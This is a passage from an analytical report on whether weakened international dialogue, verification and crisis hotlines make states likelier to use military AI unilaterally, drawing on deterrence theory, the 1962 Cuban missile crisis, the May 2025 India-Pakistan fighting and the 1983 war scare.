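# Whether Weaker International Cooperation on AI Makes Unilateral Military Use of AI More Likely

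## The claim and how it could be tested

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets and plans to commanders, and steers drones and other weapons. Several countries already use it in operations, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the political scientist Denise Garcia. International rules for it are limited. The members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, have held expert talks on autonomous weapons since 2017 without reaching a binding agreement. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced voluntary principles, and support for such declarations has fallen.

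The claim is that when international dialogue, verification and crisis communication on AI weaken, states in a crisis become more likely to use military AI unilaterally, without consulting or warning others. This causal claim needs testing because even if weak cooperation and unilateral use occur together, one might not cause the other; a hostile relationship might cause both. Some uses of AI would probably go ahead even if the governments concerned had good relations.

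### What counts as acting alone

Unilateral military AI deployment means that a state uses AI in a military operation or alert without consulting or notifying the states it affects or agreeing limits with them. A government that briefs its allies but not its adversary has still acted unilaterally towards the adversary. A government that puts missile crews on alert because an AI warning system flagged a launch has also acted unilaterally, even if nobody fires.

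An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses information or proposes actions, while a person formally decides. Human control is a person's real ability to understand, approve and stop a use of force, and states disagree on how much of it they should require. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a Brookings Institution collection by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Sun Chenghao warns that this control is often weak. Many systems nominally keep a human "in the loop" (approving each action) or "on the loop" (supervising, with the power to step in), but that person may do little more than sign off.

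The main difference between weapons and decision aids, when testing the claim, is how much outsiders can see. An attack by an armed drone leaves wreckage and radar tracks. Outsiders can't distinguish a target list drawn up by software from any other target list, so the targeted state may never learn that there was any use of AI to report.

Melanie Sisson attributes what she calls an AI-powered military crisis to either a technical failure or a government's decision to use an AI system in a way that is, knowingly or not, provocative or dangerous. The claim concerns only such decisions. A malfunction can also cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows through actions whose effect on the other side nobody intended, and a phone call may well help contain the damage. But because nobody chooses a malfunction, it is not evidence about what makes governments choose to act alone.

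Fielding a system in peacetime takes years of budgets and tests, but using it in a crisis, meaning a confrontation in which leaders see a serious chance of war and have little time to decide, may take minutes. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the decision to field a system constrains leaders when they later use it. Soldiers can work with a vague order to hold a disputed line without starting a war, but an autonomous system follows its programming even where the rules no longer make sense. Leaders who send one into a crisis have therefore limited their own options in advance. A breakdown of talks could show its effect years later, through the weapons available in a crisis, even if the hotline works perfectly.

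### What cooperation could change

International cooperation on AI has at least three parts, which matter for different decisions, though people tend to speak of it as one quantity.

Dialogue, meaning talks and shared rules, mainly influences what states deploy and what their leaders come to regard as unacceptable. Colin Kahl, another contributor to the Brookings collection, proposes that the United States and China pledge to require a person's approval for any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. He also suggests that each side notify the other of exercises with drone swarms and similar systems. Such notice is a confidence-building measure, which makes intentions or activities clearer without limiting arms.

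States use verification, such as inspections, data exchange and satellites, to check that other states keep their promises. Verification helps before a crisis by reducing how much each side must plan for the worst. The influential article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other state will not turn aggressive later, though it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of future danger.

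Military AI is hard to verify, partly because the technology also has civilian uses. Kahl points out that the same software may run in both civilian and military networks, and that even among military drones or satellites, an observer can hardly tell which ones carry AI. Disclosing enough to settle the matter might expose real vulnerabilities, which discourages governments from agreeing to it. Governments have so little verification of military AI to lose that evidence on this part of the claim has to come mostly from older weapons.

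Crisis communication, meaning contact during an emergency, can affect the decision made in that emergency by correcting a false belief before anyone acts on it. One such belief was the United States' mistaken suspicion about a Chinese ship in 2026. Crisis communication works only if the listener believes the message, so Kahl wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to use AI to fake each other's communications, and to agree on ways to authenticate text and voice.

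### Why fear might lead a state to act first

The theoretical argument for the claim starts with the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other state responds with similar steps. Jervis gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. British leaders could therefore make Germany insecure even if they sincerely wanted no country to be insecure.

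Jervis argues that the likelihood of restraint under these conditions depends on the payoffs (what a state gains from mutual restraint, what it could gain by exploiting a restrained opponent, and what it would lose if exploited) and on what each side expects the other to do. He gives most weight to what a state would lose if exploited. States that a surprise attack cannot destroy have more time and more room for error, so they need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

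Thomas Schelling studied the sharpest version of the problem in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), and then in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same. It seems a small fear on each side should grow with every round of "he thinks I think".

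Schelling worked through this problem for two calculating players and found that their fears did not compound. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, and assumed that each side has a known chance of attacking for no good reason. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40, so both wait. If it is 0.8 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.10, so both attack. The better choice changes at 0.5, and below that the players gain nothing by worrying about each other's worries. Schelling adds in a note that if the two could communicate and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot and neither would have a reason to cheat. This is probably the cleanest statement in the literature of how a crisis channel might work, but it assumes that both sides can see the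 basic dangers clearly, which is often not the case in real crises.

Fear does reinforce itself in another version of Schelling's model, where both sides are rational but rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that requires less evidence before it treats a radar echo as an attack will miss fewer real attacks but respond to more false ones. If it lowers this threshold because it feels endangered, it becomes more dangerous to its rival, which then has reason to lower its own. This version matters for AI because decision-support systems used for early warning need the same kind of threshold, and CNAS notes that the large data sets machine learning depends on may not exist for events as rare as a nuclear attack.

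### An illustrative decision model

A simple formula, far cruder than Schelling's, shows which of these quantities cooperation would have to move. It is illustrative only: nobody has measured its terms for any real crisis. A state acts at once if

B + pL > C

where B is the military gain from acting whatever the rival does, p is the chance that the rival acts first, L is the loss that the state suffers if the rival does so (and avoids by moving now), and C is the cost of acting, which includes the risk of error, escalation and the diplomatic price. Rearranging gives the level of fear at which the state stops waiting:

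p* = (C − B) / L

Take L as 100 throughout, and suppose that a working crisis channel lowers p from 0.30 to 0.10.

| Situation | B | C | Threshold p* | No channel (p = 0.30) | Channel (p = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear is the only motive | 0 | 20 | 0.20 | acts | waits |
| Some military gain as well | 15 | 20 | 0.05 | acts | acts |
| Same gain, plus a shared norm that raises the cost | 15 | 40 | 0.25 | acts | waits |
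| Gain exceeds cost | 25 | 20 | below zero | acts | acts |

With no military gain, the channel changes the state's choice and the claim holds. A gain of 15 lowers the threshold to 0.05, and the channel no longer changes the choice. A shared norm that doubles the cost of acting raises the threshold to 0.25 and makes the channel effective again. In the third row, neither the norm nor the channel would have been enough alone, so a study that looked at dialogue and crisis lines separately could wrongly conclude that both were useless. In the last row, the state acts even if it is certain that the rival will not.

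The formula also implies that a state can calm a crisis without any cooperation. If it disperses or hardens its forces so that L falls from 100 to 50, the threshold in the first row rises from 0.20 to 0.40, and the state waits even without a channel. This is Jervis's point about margins of safety. He illustrates it with the outbreak of war in 1914, when Europe's armies rushed to strike first and its navies did not. On land, both sides believed that whoever moved first could wreck the other's mobilisation, whereas at sea everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal defences ruled out a similar advantage. The same governments, with the same diplomatic contacts, made both choices. If Jervis is right about the reason, the difference came from the expected penalty for waiting, and diplomacy explains little of it.

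Two of the formula's simplifications may be wrong. The formula treats p as fixed, although a state that readies its drones may frighten its rival into moving sooner. It also has cooperation only reducing the chance of unilateral use. A reliable hotline might instead raise that chance a little by lowering C, because a leader who expects to be able to explain an action afterwards may find it less risky. Nobody knows how large that effect is in practice, but a fair test should allow for it.

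### How often fear of attack has started wars

If reciprocal fear were a powerful force, history should contain many pre-emptive wars, which states start because they believe that an attack on them is imminent. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted them in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He classed three of 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 (under 5 per cent) as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

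Dan Lindley's *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (2006) puts the share much higher, at 19 to 33 per cent of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, with 29 per cent as the best estimate. But his category also includes preventive wars, which states start because they expect to be worse off fighting later, and his method counts nearly any war that a defender of the status quo began against a state seeking to change it. Lindley acknowledges that the databases cannot separate the two types because they hold no information on how imminent the threat was. The counts are therefore compatible, and if both are roughly right, most of Lindley's cases are preventive. That would matter for AI because a government's worry about falling behind in military AI over the coming decade is a preventive fear, which a hotline does very little to ease. Verified limits might do more, but they are the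 hardest kind of cooperation to build.

James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that citing spirals of mutual suspicion or pre-emption does not by itself coherently explain why states fight. His *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) finds "decidedly mixed" support in European history for the idea that an advantage to the attacker causes war.

States have rarely started wars out of fear, which counts against the claim that poor communication about AI will frighten them into war. In the formula's terms, either p has seldom reached the threshold or C has been very high. C, the cost of starting a war, includes moral aversion as well as casualties and diplomatic damage. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper on the US Defense Department's website, identifies moral aversion to initiating war as probably the main reason the United States did not exploit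 its early nuclear monopoly.

Most unilateral uses of AI, however, fall well short of starting a war, and C is presumably lower for them. If C were 5 in the first row of the table, the threshold would drop to 0.05, and a state not nearly afraid enough to invade might still put an autonomous air defence on automatic. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, explains that even small first-strike advantages shrink the range of bargains that both sides prefer to fighting, and so contribute to wars that are not pre-emptive. Reiter's count is good evidence against a strong version of the argument from fear, but much weaker evidence against the modest version, in which frightened states loosen their control over machines.

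### Rival accounts and what would support them

Suppose contact between two states lapses, and one of them then uses military AI without warning the other. To show that the lapse caused this, an investigator has to know what cooperation existed beforehand, what the state did alone, and whether more cooperation would have changed what it did. The last is the hardest to establish, because at least three other explanations fit the same sequence of events.

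Rivalry may have caused both the weaker cooperation and the unilateral military use of AI, since states that quarrel over territory talk less and arm more. If so, crises of similar hostility should turn out alike whether or not the states had a communication channel, and existing channels should go unused just when relations worsen. Sun lends this explanation some support when he writes that the best technical arrangements will not ensure stability without political trust. Useful evidence against it would come from a case in which a channel closed for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government or a broken cable, and the states then behaved differently in the next crisis even though their quarrel had not changed.

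Causation may also run in the opposite direction, because a government that has already decided to deploy a system has good reason to avoid talks or inspections that would get in the way. The main evidence is timing. Contracts, test flights and orders that precede the walk-out favour this account, especially if the state objects only to the clause that would cover its new system and continues to cooperate elsewhere. Funding and orders are better signs of a decision than plans alone, which prove little because general staffs draw up plans for almost everything.

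Alternatively, military need may make cooperation irrelevant, as in the last row of the table. CNAS describes the military pursuit of AI as more like the routine adoption of computers and networks than an arms race, and armed forces generally do not want inferior equipment. If so, states should adopt AI at much the same pace whatever the state of diplomacy, and use it most where it works best, in wars already under way. Evidence that a state held back a useful system because of a pledge or a message would count against this explanation. CNAS supports it only in part, because it also warns that governments may cut testing short for fear that others will deploy first, and suggests that such pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Garcia likewise sees the speed of AI-enabled forces as pushing adversaries to match it. Need and fear are hard to separate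 in such cases, because what a military needs depends partly on what its rival might do.

Strong support for the original claim would come from a single rivalry in which the same two states faced similar military stakes but behaved differently after a communication channel opened or closed. Even better evidence would be records of a leader who was ready to act but stopped because of a message, or proof that a leader acted on a false belief that contact available at the time would have corrected. Older crises can supply this evidence about fear and communication, but they didn't involve modern AI, so they can't show whether AI increases what a state gains from acting or reduces what it loses.

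A last difficulty is telling whether cooperation has weakened at all. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), a 1960 essay that the journal *Dædalus* reprinted, Schelling observes that the superpowers had suspended nuclear tests for some time without a signed agreement, each presumably expecting the other to resume if it did. They also kept informal traffic rules for patrolling bombers. He thought that such restraint rested on self-interest and did not require trust. If two states let a treaty lapse and still hold back, they may be cooperating tacitly, and their restraint would then be weak evidence against the claim.

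## Direct lines between nuclear rivals: Cuba in 1962, India and Pakistan in 2025

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had no quick way to reach each other. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought for four days even though their army headquarters had a working hotline. The two crises are a rough test of the part of the claim about crisis communication. There is little sign that Washington or Moscow took steps in 1962 that a faster message would have stopped, or that the hotline held India and Pakistan back in 2025. We would expect both if slow contact makes states act alone. The evidence better fits the more modest idea that a direct line helps leaders stop once they already want to.

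### How messages travelled in 1962

The Soviet Union had shipped the missiles in secret. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October, and on 22 October he announced a naval "quarantine" to keep more weapons from reaching the island. He and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then bargained largely by letter. A messenger took Khrushchev's letters to the US embassy in Moscow, where staff translated and encoded them, then telegraphed them to the State Department, which decoded them and passed them to the White House. The historian Serhii Plokhy says in the JFK Library's *Black Saturday* that this could take up to 24 hours.

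Khrushchev looked for a way out of the crisis in his private letter of 26 October 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, and officials noted the times on it. The table traces that letter and Kennedy's answer in Washington time, seven hours behind Moscow.

| Step | Washington time | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger delivers the letter to the US embassy | 26 October, 9:43 am | |
| Embassy dates its telegram with the translation | 26 October, noon | 2 h 17 min |
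| State Department begins to receive the text | 26 October, 6:00 pm | 6 h |
| State Department passes it to the White House | 26 October, 9:15 pm | 3 h 15 min |
| Kennedy's reply goes out | 27 October, 8:05 pm | 22 h 50 min |

The message took eleven and a half hours to deliver, and deciding how to reply took about twice as long. No cable could have directly shortened the time spent deciding. An earlier exchange was faster. Khrushchev's first reply to the quarantine left the embassy at 5 pm Moscow time on 23 October, according to the heading of HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962). Kennedy's answer, in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1962), went out just under nine hours later.

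The slow delivery of Khrushchev's first letter on 26 October probably made the crisis harder to settle. Plokhy argues that when Khrushchev woke the next morning and found that the Americans had not invaded Cuba, he decided that they had backed down and that he could demand more. He sent a second letter, which also asked for the removal of US missiles from Turkey. If Kennedy had received the first letter at noon on the 26th, he might have answered before Khrushchev changed his mind. Instead, Kennedy's advisers spent part of the 27th trying to work out the order of Khrushchev's contradictory statements.

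Both leaders found ways around the delay. Moscow radio broadcast the second letter at 5 pm Moscow time because the Soviet leadership feared an invasion and did not want to wait for the telegraph, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis*, a page on the educational site JFK: The Last Speech. That evening the State Department telegraphed Kennedy's answer (*Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, 1962), and officials also handed the text to the Soviet embassy and released it to the press. Moscow used the radio again on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The CIA's *Message from Moscow* recounts that American monitors translated the broadcast and got it to the White House before the diplomatic copy arrived. Kennedy replied without waiting for the official text, as he explains in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's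 Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

By the last weekend, the two governments had improvised a fast link using a radio station and a monitoring service, but allies and generals could hear every concession made over it. Kennedy was willing to remove the missiles from Turkey but not to say so publicly, so his brother Robert, the attorney general, conveyed that promise to the Soviet ambassador in person.

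### What each side did while the letters were on their way

The two acts that created the crisis came before any of these letters. Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly, as Kennedy complained in his answer of 23 October, and Kennedy kept his discovery of them secret for six days while he chose a response. Each wanted to surprise the other, so neither would have used a hotline.

On 24 October Khrushchev sent a defiant letter, which Kennedy mistakenly took to mean that Soviet ships would run the quarantine. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), a blog post from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, explains that Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter. They turned more than 500 nautical miles from the quarantine line. A hotline would have delivered the letter sooner, but it would not have corrected Kennedy's mistake, because the letter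 did not mention the order.

American surveillance corrected the mistake instead. On 25 October the State Department's intelligence chief, Hilsman (1962), reported in *Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research* that apparently only tankers were still on course for Cuba. The Americans asked the crew of one of them, the *Bucharest*, what it was carrying. The crew answered that it was carrying petroleum products, and the navy let it pass without help from Washington or Moscow in settling the encounter.

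The delays also left room for intermediaries whose authority nobody could check. *TWE Remembers*, a history series from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes how the ABC News correspondent John Scali took a call shortly after noon on 26 October from a Soviet embassy official who later suggested terms for a settlement. Khrushchev's letter was still hours from reaching the White House. Nobody in Washington could be sure whether the official spoke for Moscow, and Soviet intelligence files opened since then have resolved only some of the questions about him.

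On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the act that came closest to starting a war. Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador that night. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), the ambassador's report to Moscow, records Kennedy's warning that the US military wanted to arm such planes and return fire, and that delay was very risky. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Khrushchev's approval, so a direct line between the two leaders could not have stopped them. But it could have let Khrushchev disown the shot within an hour or so. The president did not retaliate, but if he had been about to, a quick denial would have mattered a great deal.

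The Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis* suggests that the leaders struggled to understand each other despite the flurry of messages, and perhaps because of it. The idea that the messages added to the confusion is speculative, but it fits the events of 24 and 27 October. On 24 October, a letter that concealed its sender's real orders misled Kennedy, and on 27 October, several conflicting messages confused his advisers. Faster communication would have helped with the conflicting messages but would not have exposed the concealed orders.

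### The 1963 hotline and its first war

Both governments still concluded that they needed a faster link. Their representatives signed an agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it took effect the same day. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), in the copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), required each side to maintain the equipment on its own territory, keep the link working continuously and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The United States wanted to save the link for emergencies. FAS's *Hotline* gives the American example of a military crisis that appeared to threaten either state directly and was moving too fast for normal consultation.

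Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward". It did not require either leader to use the line, warn the other of anything or tell the truth on it, and it included no way to check what they said. In the terms used so far, it provided crisis communication but not dialogue or verification.

The hotline was a teletype, a machine that prints out at one end what an operator types at the other, though people often describe it as a telephone. The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Text is slower than speech, but it leaves a record and spares leaders from reacting on the spot through an interpreter. A 1984 agreement added facsimile machines, which could also send maps and charts, according to the Aerospace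 Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). For the letter of 26 October 1962, a teletype would have saved most of the nine hours between the embassy's telegram and the White House, but the translation and the 23 hours of deliberation would have remained.

The line had its first serious test in the Six-Day War of June 1967. On 5 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to ask for American help in stopping the fighting between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and President Lyndon Johnson used it to reply. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin why, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake the flights for an American intervention in the war. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might act militarily if Israel did not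 halt its advance into Syria. Johnson replied over the line, but he also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria and left Soviet ships to detect the movement.

Johnson therefore used the line to give notice of one military move but not of another in the same week. He wanted the first to reassure Moscow and the second to put pressure on it. The *Liberty* message is good evidence that a direct line can make a later act less unilateral, but the fleet movement shows that leaders sometimes prefer to let the other side worry.

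### Which arrangements survived in May 2025

The hotline between India and Pakistan connects their directors general of military operations, the generals who run operations at each army's headquarters. It was more than fifty years old when gunmen killed 26 people on 22 April 2025 at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of being behind the attack, and Pakistan denied the accusation.

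Other forms of cooperation broke down almost at once. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), a study for the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) based on 30 interviews with experts and former officials and officers, describes the sequence. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin and had survived every crisis since 1960. India also expelled Pakistani diplomats and closed the main land crossing. The next day Pakistan shut its airspace, stopped trade with India and threatened to suspend all bilateral agreements, including the Simla Agreement of 1972.

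A channel between the Indian and Pakistani national security advisers had helped to calm earlier crises but had since fallen out of use. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction by the political scientist Christopher Clary, describes how Pakistan made its intelligence chief national security adviser to revive the channel. Pakistan's military later said that the two advisers had held no direct talks.

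The military hotline still worked. Both sides also kept to a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Separate agreements required each side to notify the other of large peacetime exercises and ballistic missile tests, but not of attacks.

The killings at Pahalgam set off both the cut in cooperation and India's unilateral use of force two weeks later, so this sequence supports the claim less than it first appears to. The Stimson Center recalls that after 22 April most observers took an Indian response for granted and debated its form and scale. India had also used force after attacks in Kashmir in 2016 and 2019, while the water treaty was fully in effect. Suspending the treaty was probably an early part of the punishment rather than a cause of the military action.

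### Four days of fighting

India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir shortly after 1 am on 7 May. It avoided military targets and called the strikes "non-escalatory". By India's account, it then used the hotline to say that it would stop there if Pakistan did not escalate. If that is right, India consulted Pakistan in a sense, but only about what would happen after the strikes. Warning Pakistan beforehand would have given its air defences time to prepare.

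The offer did not work. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft that morning, and there is evidence for as many as four. Pakistan could have treated this as enough of a response, but it appears to have sent drones, and by India's account missiles, at targets in western and northern India on the next two nights. India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in return.

Pakistan publicly denied its drone attacks, and the denial had much the same effect as Khrushchev's letter of 24 October. India presented its strikes of 8 May as a response in the same domain and at the same intensity. Pakistanis who believed their government's denial saw the strikes as new and unprovoked aggression, and some members of the elite complained privately that Pakistan should have hit back the night before. A hotline could have cleared this up only if Pakistan had been willing to use it to admit the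 attacks it was denying in public.

In the heaviest exchange, before dawn on 10 May, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan near the capital, and Pakistan launched ballistic missiles and larger drones at Indian bases. Nur Khan is more than a kilometre from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations, but in the same military district. The 1988 agreement did not protect the base. Some of McClafferty's interviewees credit the agreement with keeping strikes away from nuclear sites, and it may well have helped, but India had strong reasons to avoid those sites anyway.

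McClafferty concludes that the two governments escalated mostly on purpose, which counts against the argument from fear. India struck on 7 May to punish Pakistan and to show that it could reach any part of the country, not because it thought Pakistan was about to attack. In the formula from the previous section, the gain from acting exceeded the cost, and less fear of attack would not have changed India's decision.

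### How autonomous the drones were

This was the first fighting between India and Pakistan in which both sides attacked with drones. The Stimson Center lists the main types, based on official statements, press reports and photographs of debris. India reportedly used the Israeli-made Harpy and its newer variant, the Harop, against radars, with British Banshee target drones probably serving as decoys. Pakistan used Turkish-made Songar drones and, on the last night, the larger Yiha-III, which crashes into its target and explodes. Indian newspapers reported that many of the other Pakistani drones were cheap models meant to clutter radar screens and locate air defences.

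The Harpy and the Harop are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The Harpy comes closest to the definition of an autonomous weapon system used here. Once launched, it searches for radar signals and dives at their source without human approval. It could do this long before modern machine learning, so we can learn little about recent AI from its autonomy. The Harop carries a camera that lets an operator choose a target or call off an attack. An operator flies the Songar drone and fires its weapon remotely. Debris cannot show how far the operators used or overrode the automatic functions in May 2025.

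None of the official statements that the Stimson Center quotes attributes the choice of a target to AI. Indian briefers described targets, numbers and damage. Pakistani officers credited their success in the air on 7 May to situational awareness and their work on the electromagnetic environment, which could involve AI or simply mean good radar and data links. The crisis is therefore a poor test of military AI, though it is a good test of hotlines.

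The 2025 fighting bears on a warning CNAS gave in 2021, that leaders might take greater risks if they believed AI systems put fewer lives in danger. In May 2025 neither India nor Pakistan appears to have sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, while both sent drones night after night. They kept their pilots back because they respected each other's air defences. Without drones, though, both governments would have had fewer ways to keep fighting on 8 and 9 May, and some of those ways would have been more frightening to order. A state doesn't need advanced autonomy to send drones instead of pilots.

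AI played a clearer role in the information war. McClafferty describes deepfakes (fabricated video and audio) of Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat. Her interviewees on both sides found it hard to tell authentic reports from false ones. An established military line has an added benefit in these conditions because the officer who answers at least knows who is calling.

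### The call that stopped the fighting

Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, at 9:15 am Indian time on 10 May, but Ghai did not answer. India says he was in meetings, but the Stimson Center thinks the Indian government was probably still deciding what he should say. Around noon, Pakistan asked again for a call through its mission in New Delhi. The two generals spoke briefly at 1:15 pm, four hours after the first attempt. In a second call at 3:30 pm, they agreed to a ceasefire that would take effect at 5 pm.

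Accounts differ on how much the line was used before then. McClafferty's interviewees say both sides used it throughout the crisis, whereas The Independent reports that the commanders first spoke directly on 10 May. Both accounts can be true if more junior officers passed the earlier messages.

The dispute over the role of outside mediation is more political. At 5:25 pm Indian time, President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire after what he called a night of talks mediated by the United States. Pakistan thanked Washington, but India insisted that the ceasefire was a bilateral arrangement that Pakistan had asked for. India also denied Trump's claim that trade had been an inducement and Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that the two countries would hold broad talks at a neutral site.

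The timing suggests that the Americans played a large part in the ceasefire. Vice President JD Vance called India's prime minister on the evening of 9 May, after alarming intelligence that nobody has fully explained. On the morning of the 10th, Rubio appears to have won Pakistan's agreement to pursue a ceasefire. According to an Indian journalist close to the government, when Rubio told India's foreign minister, the minister replied that any proposal must come through the military channel. *How India and Pakistan agreed to an uneasy truce*, a CNN report by Sehgal, Saifi and colleagues, cites Pakistani officials who said the ceasefire had been in the works for days.

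Both governments' versions can be largely true, because Washington established that each side was willing to stop and the generals then settled the terms. McClafferty's interviewees similarly say that the hotline depends on political leaders who are ready to de-escalate. The hotline also allowed India to accept a ceasefire without accepting a mediator, which American diplomacy could not do. India has insisted since 1972 on settling its disputes with Pakistan bilaterally, and a call between two generals was consistent with that position.

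India and Pakistan would probably have stopped fighting without the hotline, since Washington was already relaying messages and the 1962 crisis ended without one. But the terms would have gone through Washington, whose public account India rejected within a day, and even a few more hours of confusion could have led to another round of strikes on bases near nuclear forces.

### What a line can change

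In both crises, leaders made the opening moves deliberately and had reasons to keep them secret. A hotline does little to prevent such acts, and its record with later acts is uneven. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* probably removed one source of alarm, but India's offer of 7 May failed to stop Pakistan from retaliating. The hotline's clearest contribution came at the end of the 2025 crisis, on 10 May.

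Speed is a further difficulty if states come to rely on AI. CNAS raises the possibility that combat between automated systems could move too fast for people to control. A call answered after four hours can still help end a four-day conflict, but it may be of no use against a weapon that picks its target within minutes of launch, unless the government that launched it can recall it. Without a way to recall such weapons, governments would have to use a direct line mainly before launch, when they have been least inclined to use one.

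States may set up hotlines when they are already willing to talk, so the benefits credited to hotlines may come from that willingness instead. The Cuban crisis partly supports this objection. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line, but they wanted an agreement badly enough to communicate through a radio station, an ambassador and possibly a journalist. The hotline set up afterwards sped up contact between two governments that had already shown they would seek it.

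India and Pakistan fit the objection less well. McClafferty notes that their hotline went unused in some earlier crises because each side feared the other would use it to deceive. Two states can evidently keep a line for decades and still be unwilling to use it in some crises, so its value varies from one crisis to the next.

This also makes the effect hard to measure statistically. Rivals install hotlines because they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could show more crises among states that have them and make the lines look harmful. Comparing crises in which leaders did and did not call would have the opposite bias, because leaders often call after deciding to calm things down. A convincing study would have to follow the same rivals over time, record failed and ignored calls as well as successful ones, and account for the stakes. It would still miss the crises that a call prevented,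 since these may never enter a data set.

The fighting between India and Pakistan was heavier in 2025, when their hotline stayed in use, than in the earlier crises in which it fell silent. McClafferty reports sustained use of the line in 2025 and rates that confrontation as the most severe between the two countries since their 1971 war. Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, an Arms Control Association article, call it the worst direct violence since the Kargil War of 1999. The hotline is unlikely to have caused the heavier fighting, because both armies had new missiles and drones and India had become readier to use force. If the line restrained the two governments at all, these changes outweighed its effect.

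## The 1983 war scare: computer warnings when the superpowers barely spoke

In 1983 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was looking for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack and using a computer to score how far Soviet power had fallen behind. That September a Soviet satellite system falsely reported incoming American missiles. In November, while NATO rehearsed nuclear war, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on an unusual alert. No attack followed, and historians disagree about how close one came. Soviet leaders probably feared American intentions in general, but there is little evidence that they expected an attack that November.

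### The contacts that remained

Washington and Moscow were still talking. Their embassies were open, the 1963 hotline was in place and negotiators were discussing nuclear arms in Geneva. Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, became Soviet leader in November 1982. At his predecessor's funeral, he met the US vice president and secretary of state and asked for a businesslike dialogue. In June 1983 he told a former American ambassador that miscalculation might lead to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles takes these meetings as signs that Andropov wanted better relations.

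The meetings settled little. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a missile defence programme. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, wrote that recent events had dispelled any illusion that Reagan's policy might improve. He was gravely ill by then and had not appeared in public since August. When American Pershing II missiles reached West Germany at the end of the year, he reportedly ordered his negotiators to leave Geneva.

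Soviet fear of the Pershing II rested partly on an overestimate of its range. The missile could fly 1,800 km, not far enough to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 km. The Soviets calculated that it cut the warning of an attack on the capital to about eight minutes. An exchange of technical data might have corrected the mistake, if the Soviets had believed the American figures.

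### How RYaN worked

The KGB's programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Andropov announced it at a secret meeting in May 1981 and said the Reagan administration was preparing for a possible first strike, according to the Nuclear Museum. He may not have believed an attack was likely. Two months later he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to win without fighting.

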